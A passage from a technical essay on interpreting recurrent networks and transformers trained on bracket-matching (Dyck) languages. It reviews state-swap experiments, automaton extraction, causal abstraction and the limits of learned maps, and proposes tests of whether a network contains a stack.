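| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

As a control, Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, which removed the learned scaling by position, and accuracy fell to 21 percent. In the two smallest networks, only the edit by size worked. In the largest ones, swapping separate subspaces also worked, so a successful edit does not prove that a network uses only the code the edit assumes. They suggest that the edit by size works in the large networks because these also close their input gates in order, which the scaling rule can imitate.

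Probes can also miss this code. In the 64-unit networks, neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe could read the whole sequence at once, but probes that removed one token before reading the next succeeded.

Csordás and colleagues write that a code based on size suits recall in either the original or the reverse order. Brackets close in reverse order, so a network could store the newest bracket at the largest size, as in the fractal codes described earlier. A linear probe would then miss the lower stack entries, as it largely did in the baseline models of Takashiro and colleagues. But Takashiro's LSTM had 512 units per layer, while the GRUs Csordás studied relied on size alone only when they had 64 units or fewer. A code based on size could therefore explain the baselines' low probe scores, but this is not especially likely.

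*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) also used swaps to find counters in GRUs and LSTMs, which had to produce as many items as they had just been shown. When the task had several kinds of item, the results best matched a program with two variables, a single count and the current phase of the task. A network trained with one kind of item instead matched a program that counted the items shown and the items produced separately. The single count equals the difference between those two counts, so swaps have to be precise to tell the programs apart.

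Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, edited the memory of a GRU that navigated mazes while seeing only a 3 × 3 area. With an empty memory, the GRU typically took about 250 steps to settle on a route. With a state copied from a run that had already settled, it took about 50. Li and colleagues then tested the part of the state most closely correlated with the shape of the routes. When they kept that part and randomized everything else, the GRU still took about 50 steps. When they randomized only that part, it went back to about 250. Together, the two edits show that the result depended on which part of the state they randomized, not on how much they randomized.

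### A proposed transplant for the FSRM

A similar experiment, proposed here, could test whether the FSRM uses individual stack entries. Suppose one run of the network has read the host string `(<{` and another the donor string `([{`. The stacks have the same depth and top, and differ only in the second bracket. A researcher would replace the host run's state with the donor's, then feed each of the network's answers back in as its next token.

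If the network works like a stack, the answers after the transplant should be `}`, `]`, `)` and `*`. Without the transplant, the host's answers would be `}`, `>`, `)` and `*`. The first answer is the same in both cases, so the transplant should have no visible effect until the network has closed one bracket and needs the entry below.

Copying the whole state, however, would not show which code the network uses. Between tokens, the FSRM carries the state of layer 1, the queue of four summaries, the state of layer 2, and the latest readout from layer 2, which feeds back into that layer. If all of these came from the donor, the host run would become an exact copy of the donor run and give the donor's answers whatever code the network used. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues were bound to get full recovery after the last attention step. The strings are also so short that the queue still contains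 a summary of every bracket.

A more informative version would change only one stack entry:

1. Add the pairs `AaBb` to the end of both strings. The stacks stay the same, but all four summaries in the queue now come from the same tokens.
2. Use other strings to find the directions that encode the second bracket from the top in each of the four carried parts. With 30 bracket types, there could be up to 29 directions in each.
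3. Replace the host's values along those directions with the donor's, then rescale the vectors in both layers to length 1, as the network itself does after every update. The queue needs the same edit, since its summaries can also carry older brackets.
4. Feed the network's answers back in until it outputs `*`.

A donor that shares none of the host's brackets would make the test stronger. In the table below, `C` and `c` are a pair, as are `D` and `d`:

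| Edit to the host `(<{` | Answers predicted for a stack |
|---|---|
| None | `}` `>` `)` `*` |
| Second bracket from `([{` | `}` `]` `)` `*` |
| Second bracket from `C[D` | `}` `]` `)` `*` |
| Whole state from `C[D` | `d` `]` `c` `*` |
| Second bracket from `C<D` (control) | `}` `>` `)` `*` |
| Random directions from `C[D` (control) | `}` `>` `)` `*` |

The third row is the most useful because neither string would produce those answers on its own. To produce them, the network would have to combine one entry from the donor with two from the host.

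The researcher should repeat the test from many random starting states. Swapping states between two runs of the same string would show whether the starting state alone can change the network's answers. If the test works on short strings, adding hundreds of closed bracket pairs before the edit would show whether the network still uses the same directions after a long delay.

### A proposed depth-only edit

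A second proposed experiment would write a new depth into the FSRM without changing the bracket types. After the network has read `([{`, the researcher would change the depth from 3 to 2, leave the type directions alone and again feed the answers back in. Different mechanisms predict different answers:

| Mechanism | Predicted answers |
|---|---|
| Slots alone determine every answer | `}` `]` `)` `*` |
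| Slots determine the type, and a separate counter determines when to output `*` | `}` `]` `*` |
| A counter selects the last bracket stored at the current depth | `]` `)` `*` |

In the second row, the counter reaches 0 after two closings, so the network outputs `*` while `(` is still open. In the third row, which is the design that Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn describe, lowering the count makes the network skip `{` at once, although the bracket's type is still in memory.

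The controls would be a step of the same length in a random direction and an edit that writes in the depth the state already has. The researcher should also check that probes for the bracket types give the same results before and after the edit. Keeping those results the same may be impossible in a network that uses only slots, because its depth is the number of filled slots. Lowering the depth reading there could leave several slots partly empty, a state that no string would produce, and the answers might then match none of the rows. Unchanged answers would also be hard to interpret, because the network might have a second copy of the depth in directions the probe missed.

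## What would justify saying that the network contains a stack

The transplant and the depth edit test what we would expect if the network contained a stack, but they don't define what containing one means. The network's hidden state is a vector of numbers, not a list that anyone can inspect, so a useful definition has to say how the vector would correspond to a list, and how it must change each time the network reads a bracket for that correspondence to hold.

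### The push-and-pop condition

Let D be a map that assigns a stack to each hidden state. Let f_x be the network's update on reading bracket x, and let S_x be the matching stack operation, a push if x is an opening bracket and a pop if it is a closing one. The network keeps a stack, in this sense, if D assigns the empty stack to the starting state and the following holds for every state h that the network can reach and every bracket x that is legal there:

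`D(f_x(h)) = S_x(D(h))`

On the left, the network processes the bracket first, and then D turns the new state into a stack. On the right, D turns the old state into a stack first, and then an ordinary push or pop is applied to that stack. For the FSRM, h includes the state of both layers and the queue between them, and f_x includes all the inner updates for one token.

The one-number code of Siegelmann and Sontag passes this test. D reads the number's base-4 digits, with 1 for `(` and 3 for `[`:

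| Bracket read | Network first, then D | D first, then the stack operation |
|---|---|---|
| `[`, from h = 0.25 | h becomes 0.8125, which D maps to `([` | D maps 0.25 to `(`, and pushing `[` gives `([` |
| `]`, from h = 0.8125 | h becomes 0.25, which D maps to `(` | D maps 0.8125 to `([`, and popping gives `(` |

D may map many hidden states to the same stack. In the hand-built slot network, the states after `([` and `([()` share no active units, but D can map both to `([`. The condition also admits the design that counts depth and stores the last bracket opened at each depth. Closed brackets stay in that design's memory, but D can ignore every entry above the current depth. Programs often implement stacks this way, with an array and a pointer to the top entry.

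Any recurrent network that never makes a mistake satisfies the condition for some D. Let D(h) be the list that comes from feeding the network its own answers, as described earlier. This list is the correct stack before and after every bracket, so the two sides of the equation agree. Even a table of 25 million unrelated states would satisfy the condition in this way.

A stronger version also covers deliberate changes to the state. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state it for any system L and any algorithm H:

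`τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))`

Here τ plays the role of D, i is a change that a researcher makes to the system, and ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm. Running the changed system and then mapping the result must give the same answer as running the changed algorithm. If it does, H is a causal abstraction of L. For example, if a researcher changes the second entry of the stack `(<{` to `[` and the network then reads `}`, D must give `([`.

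The table of unrelated states has no separate part that holds the second entry, so this change would require replacing the whole state. Geiger and colleagues trace the requirement for separate parts to the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed it because looser definitions let almost any physical object count as running almost any program.

### Five claims, from weak to strong

Researchers can mean quite different things when they report stack-like behaviour. The table orders the possible claims by strength:

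| Claim about the hidden state | Evidence for it | What could produce the same evidence without a stack |
|---|---|---|
| It correlates with depth | A probe, plot or scalar follows depth | A counter, or a fading memory of recent brackets |
| It carries the stack contents | A map reads the type of every open bracket, in order | A record of every token read |
| It updates the contents as a stack does | The push-and-pop condition holds for one simple map, fixed in advance | A table with one state per stack, if the map can read it |
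| The network uses the contents for its answers | Changing one entry changes only the answer for that bracket | A memory that stores brackets separately but works only for familiar stacks |
| The same rule works beyond the trained depth | The same map and the same edits work on deeper stacks | A rule that fails at some still greater depth |

Ablation studies help test whether a network uses the stack contents it carries, since removing a readable variable sometimes leaves the network's answers unchanged. Geiger and colleagues list a further requirement, that part of a system represents something only if that part can be wrong. For example, if the entry for `[` came to stand for `<`, the network should answer `>` when that bracket reaches the top.

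The FSRM's mistakes could test this. On 1-regular runs of 100,000 tokens, it gives many wrong answers for the one bracket it has to retain. If that entry had changed from `[` to `<`, the network should output `>` after every later pair, and D should read `<` from its state. Wrong answers that varied from pair to pair would suggest that the network no longer held any definite entry.

### Extracting an automaton from the states

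In the 1990s, researchers looked for symbolic structure by clustering hidden states and treating each cluster as one state of a finite automaton. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided the range of each unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of an N-unit network into q^N boxes. Starting from the initial state, they fed in every symbol and recorded which box the network moved to. The first hidden state to enter a box represented the whole box. When no new boxes appeared, a standard algorithm merged automaton states that gave the same result for every further input.

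Different values of q gave different automata from the same network, and several of them classified every training string correctly. Omlin and Giles chose the smallest of these. They tested the choice on networks with eight state units, trained to recognize the language of a random ten-state automaton. With 1,000 training strings, the average error rates on random strings of 1,000 symbols were:

| Classifier | Error rate |
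|---|---|
| The trained networks | 4.59% |
| The smallest automaton consistent with the training strings | 0.02% |
| Other consistent automata | 4.41% |

The smallest automaton matched the language best, but it can't be an exact description of the network it came from, because it was almost always right about the language and the network was wrong more often.

Kolen (1994), in *Fool's Gold*, objected to the whole approach on two grounds. One is that nearby states may separate. Kolen followed a thousand states of a three-unit network, all starting within 0.01 of one point. After 17 updates they no longer gave the same output, and after 50 they had spread over the full region the network's states move through. However small the boxes, two states in the same box would eventually separate, so the extracted machine would seem to behave at random even though the network does not.

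Kolen's other objection is that the observer's choice of boxes can create the structure. Suppose an observer samples the position of a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals, writing `r` when the dot is in the right half and `l` when it is in the left. A wheel that turns 60 degrees between samples can produce `rrrlll`, and one that turns 36 degrees can produce `rrrrrlllll`. Across wheels of many speeds, the sequences have equal or nearly equal numbers of `r` and `l`, like n opening brackets followed by n closing ones, and a machine that recognizes them all needs a counter or a stack. If the observer instead divides the circle into thirds, labeled `r`, `c` and `l`, the same 60-degree wheel produces `rrccll`. Recognizing sequences of this kind requires matching three numbers, which no single stack can do.

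The wheel takes no input and the observer invents its output, whereas a bracket network must give an answer that the string determines. Kolen also cites the standard definition from automata theory, by which two states are the same exactly when they lead to the same outputs for every future input. This definition needs no boxes, but nobody can try every future input.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, get closer to it by drawing boundaries only where the network's behaviour requires them. Their method uses L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking questions:

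1. L* asks the network to accept or reject particular strings and proposes an automaton that fits the answers.
2. The method compares this automaton with a second one, built by dividing the network's hidden space into regions. At first there is only one region.
3. Where the two disagree about a string, the network's own answer decides. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample. If the division is too coarse, the method splits a region.

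Every state in the final automaton therefore reflects a difference that shows up on some actual string, which largely resolves the concern that the boxes are arbitrary. The method still can't guarantee that the automaton and the network agree on all strings.

Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from a GRU and an LSTM trained on balanced round brackets mixed with letters, nested up to 11 deep. Both networks classified all of roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. The extracted automata handled nesting to depth 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98 percent of the training strings. Their method also found an unbalanced string that the GRU wrongly accepted, despite its perfect training score. By contrast, dividing the hidden states into up to 100 clusters in advance produced automata that only roughly followed the language to depth 3 and accepted some unbalanced strings.

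With one bracket type, the automata extracted with L* are counters. Each proposed automaton worked up to some depth, and each counterexample added one more level, so the result contains no general rule for pushing. An automaton for Dyck-(30,5) would need a separate state for each of the 25 million possible stacks. Extraction can show that a network distinguishes between stacks, but saying that it contains a stack also means claiming that the transitions between those states follow a common rule.

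Whether nearby states drift apart depends on the network. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observed that networks can become true finite automata if they are trained long enough, because their states settle into attractors. Das and Mozer designed a network that learns to pull its state back to one of a finite set. One could test the FSRM for drift by running the same string from two slightly different states and measuring whether the distance between the states shrinks.

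### Counts that behave like variables

The swap experiments in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) tested a simpler claim of the same form, that a network holds a number as a variable. The networks had to produce one response token for each item in a set of 1 to 20. The training data left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17, and the networks reached over 99 percent accuracy on the task before the analysis began.

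Grant and colleagues learned a map that separates the hidden state into a part for the count, a part for the phase of the task and a remainder. They then copied the count from one run into another. A swap succeeded only if the network produced every remaining response token and stopped at the right place. The results depended heavily on what they swapped:

| Recurrent network | Part swapped | Successful swaps |
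|---|---|---|
| LSTM with 20 units | Two units that visibly follow the count | 39.9% |
| LSTM with 20 units | One learned direction for the count | 82.6% |
| GRUs with one token for both items and responses | A single count, found by a general linear map | Over 95% |
| The same GRUs | Separate counts of items and responses, found by a general linear map | Over 95% |

The first row shows that correlation can mislead, since the two units look like a count on a plot but do not act as one in most swaps. The last two rows show that two different programs can fit the same network, since a linear map can subtract one of the separate counts from the other. When Grant and colleagues allowed only rotations of the hidden state, neither program fitted these GRUs well. General linear maps are more permissive, but with them a third program still reached only 89.4 percent on these GRUs and 72.2 percent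 on GRUs trained with separate tokens for items and responses.

The count was also graded, in that swaps in GRUs with separate tokens failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. In a computer program, replacing 3 with 17 is no harder than replacing 3 with 4, so Grant and colleagues call the network's variables "symbol-like". Part of the effect may come from uneven practice, because a network that counts to 17 passes through all the smaller numbers. The examples used to learn the map also contained more small counts, so the map may be less accurate for large ones.

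Two-layer transformers solved the task by recomputing the answer from the earlier tokens each time, without carrying a count from token to token. Grant and colleagues replaced the latest token's entire state after the first layer with one from another sequence. If that state had held a running count, the transformer should have continued from the new number, but it finished the original sequence correctly in 96.4 percent of trials, or 94.9 percent when the sequences also contained filler tokens. Grant and colleagues also prove that a transformer needs another attention layer for every further step of a running count, so two layers could not have carried one through these sequences. The push-and-pop condition therefore suits recurrent networks much better than shallow transformers, where there may be no single state for D to read.

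### Why inspecting one component can mislead

A network may also keep track of open brackets in a way that none of its parts reveals. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied two-layer transformers on bounded Dyck languages. They assumed that the first layer supplies only the type and depth of each bracket, then worked out what the second layer's attention must do for the transformer to predict optimally at every length. Their condition concerns the attention scores that two closing brackets, q_1 and q_2, give to any matching pair of earlier brackets:

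`score(open, q_1) − score(close, q_1) = score(open, q_2) − score(close, q_2)`

Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the condition fixes the ratio between the weights on an opening bracket and its partner, whichever closing bracket is attending to them. The layer can then use vectors for the two partners that cancel each other. Wen and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary under mild assumptions, and sufficient if the rest of the transformer is suitably built.

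Uniform attention meets this condition because all its scores are equal. Suppose a transformer attends equally to every token in `([{}`. The vectors for `{` and `}` cancel, leaving the sum of the vectors for `(` and `[`, divided by the number of tokens. After `([{}<>`, the sum is the same but the divisor is larger, and a normalization step removes that difference. The result depends only on the brackets that are still open, but a plot of the attention would show no sign of a stack.

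Trained transformers vary in the same way. Wen and colleagues found that transformers with at least 97 percent accuracy did not typically develop stack-like attention, but those studied by Sharma and colleagues did. A stack-like pattern in one trained network is therefore weak evidence about other networks, and the absence of such a pattern is weak evidence against a stack. These theorems apply to transformers, but the hand-built encodings described earlier show that recurrent networks have similar freedom. A test of the whole update, such as the push-and-pop condition, does not rely on any one component.

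### Why the map needs limits

If D can be any function at all, it can do the network's work. Consider a network that merely records what it reads. It numbers the tokens `(`, `)`, `[` and `]` from 1 to 4, starts at h = 0 and applies the same update to each:

`h → (h + token)/5`

After `([]`, h is 0.928, or 0.431 in base 5, whose digits list the three tokens from newest to oldest. Suppose D reads these digits, runs the ordinary stack algorithm on them and returns the answer, here `(`. This D satisfies the push-and-pop condition for strings of any length, given enough digits, but all the popping happens in D rather than in the network.

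Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result that also covers swaps between runs. They show that some map aligns any network with any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
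- The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into its layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They used reversible neural networks as maps and measured how often swaps produced the output that the algorithm predicted. One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. Swaps produced the predicted output over 80 percent of the time in a network with random weights. Guessing would often be right on this yes-or-no task, but a random network has learned nothing about equality. On a task of identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something, the rate reached 100 percent with randomly initialized language models. These networks do not solve their tasks, so the problem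 extends beyond the theorem's assumptions.

Restricting D to linear maps removes much of this freedom. In the language models, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only after full training. But a linear map would miss a perfect stack stored in a single number. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

In response, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some map makes the two match. But they argue that such a match explains little unless it helps predict what the network will do in new cases. The experiments support this distinction. A learned map failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on sentences with names that were not in its training data.

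Dyck-(30,5) suits this kind of test well. Researchers could learn D from stacks in which certain combinations of types never occur, such as `[` directly below `{`, and test it on stacks that contain them. They could repeat the test on an untrained copy of the network, using the same family of maps and the same amount of data. If D worked on the new combinations only for the trained network, it would be much harder to attribute the popping to the map.

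### Is a bounded, approximate stack symbolic?

Limited depth is a poor reason to deny that the network contains a stack. Every stack in a real computer has a maximum size, and programmers still call it a stack because the same two rules, push and pop, work at every level below that limit. These rules are also much shorter to describe than a table of individual transitions. In Dyck-(30,5), each of the 25,137,930 non-empty stacks has one push that creates it and one pop that removes its top, which makes about 50 million legal transitions. An arbitrary table of these would take about 1.2 billion bits. The FSRM's 1.41 million parameters hold about 45 million bits at standard precision, far too few for such a table. If the FSRM handles most of these stacks, pushing and popping is the obvious candidate explanation.

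Small errors need not rule out a stack either. Geiger and colleagues point out that one can always write a more complicated algorithm that reproduces a network's mistakes and therefore fits the network better than the simple algorithm does. The simple algorithm may still be the better explanation if it predicts more about new inputs, and it also provides a standard for identifying which outputs are mistakes.

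The argument against saying that a network contains a stack depends on how its errors are distributed. A program either has a symbol stored or doesn't, and it handles the fifth entry of a stack exactly as it handles the second. If a network's accuracy falls steadily as entries get older or deeper, just as swapping counts worked less well for larger counts, then "stack" describes the network only at its best and omits a regular feature of how it works. Kolen goes further and argues that ideas from automata theory make no sense for systems with continuous states. That seems too strong, since the hand-built slot networks use continuous units and still return every value to exactly 0 or 1 after each token.

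The graded errors are the more serious objection, and they are measurable. If a network has a real five-entry stack in shifting slots, a sixth bracket pushes the oldest entry off the end and leaves the other five intact. The network should then close five brackets correctly and output `*`, although one bracket is still open. A graded memory should already make more errors on the lower entries at depths 4 and 5, and a sixth bracket should make those errors somewhat more frequent.
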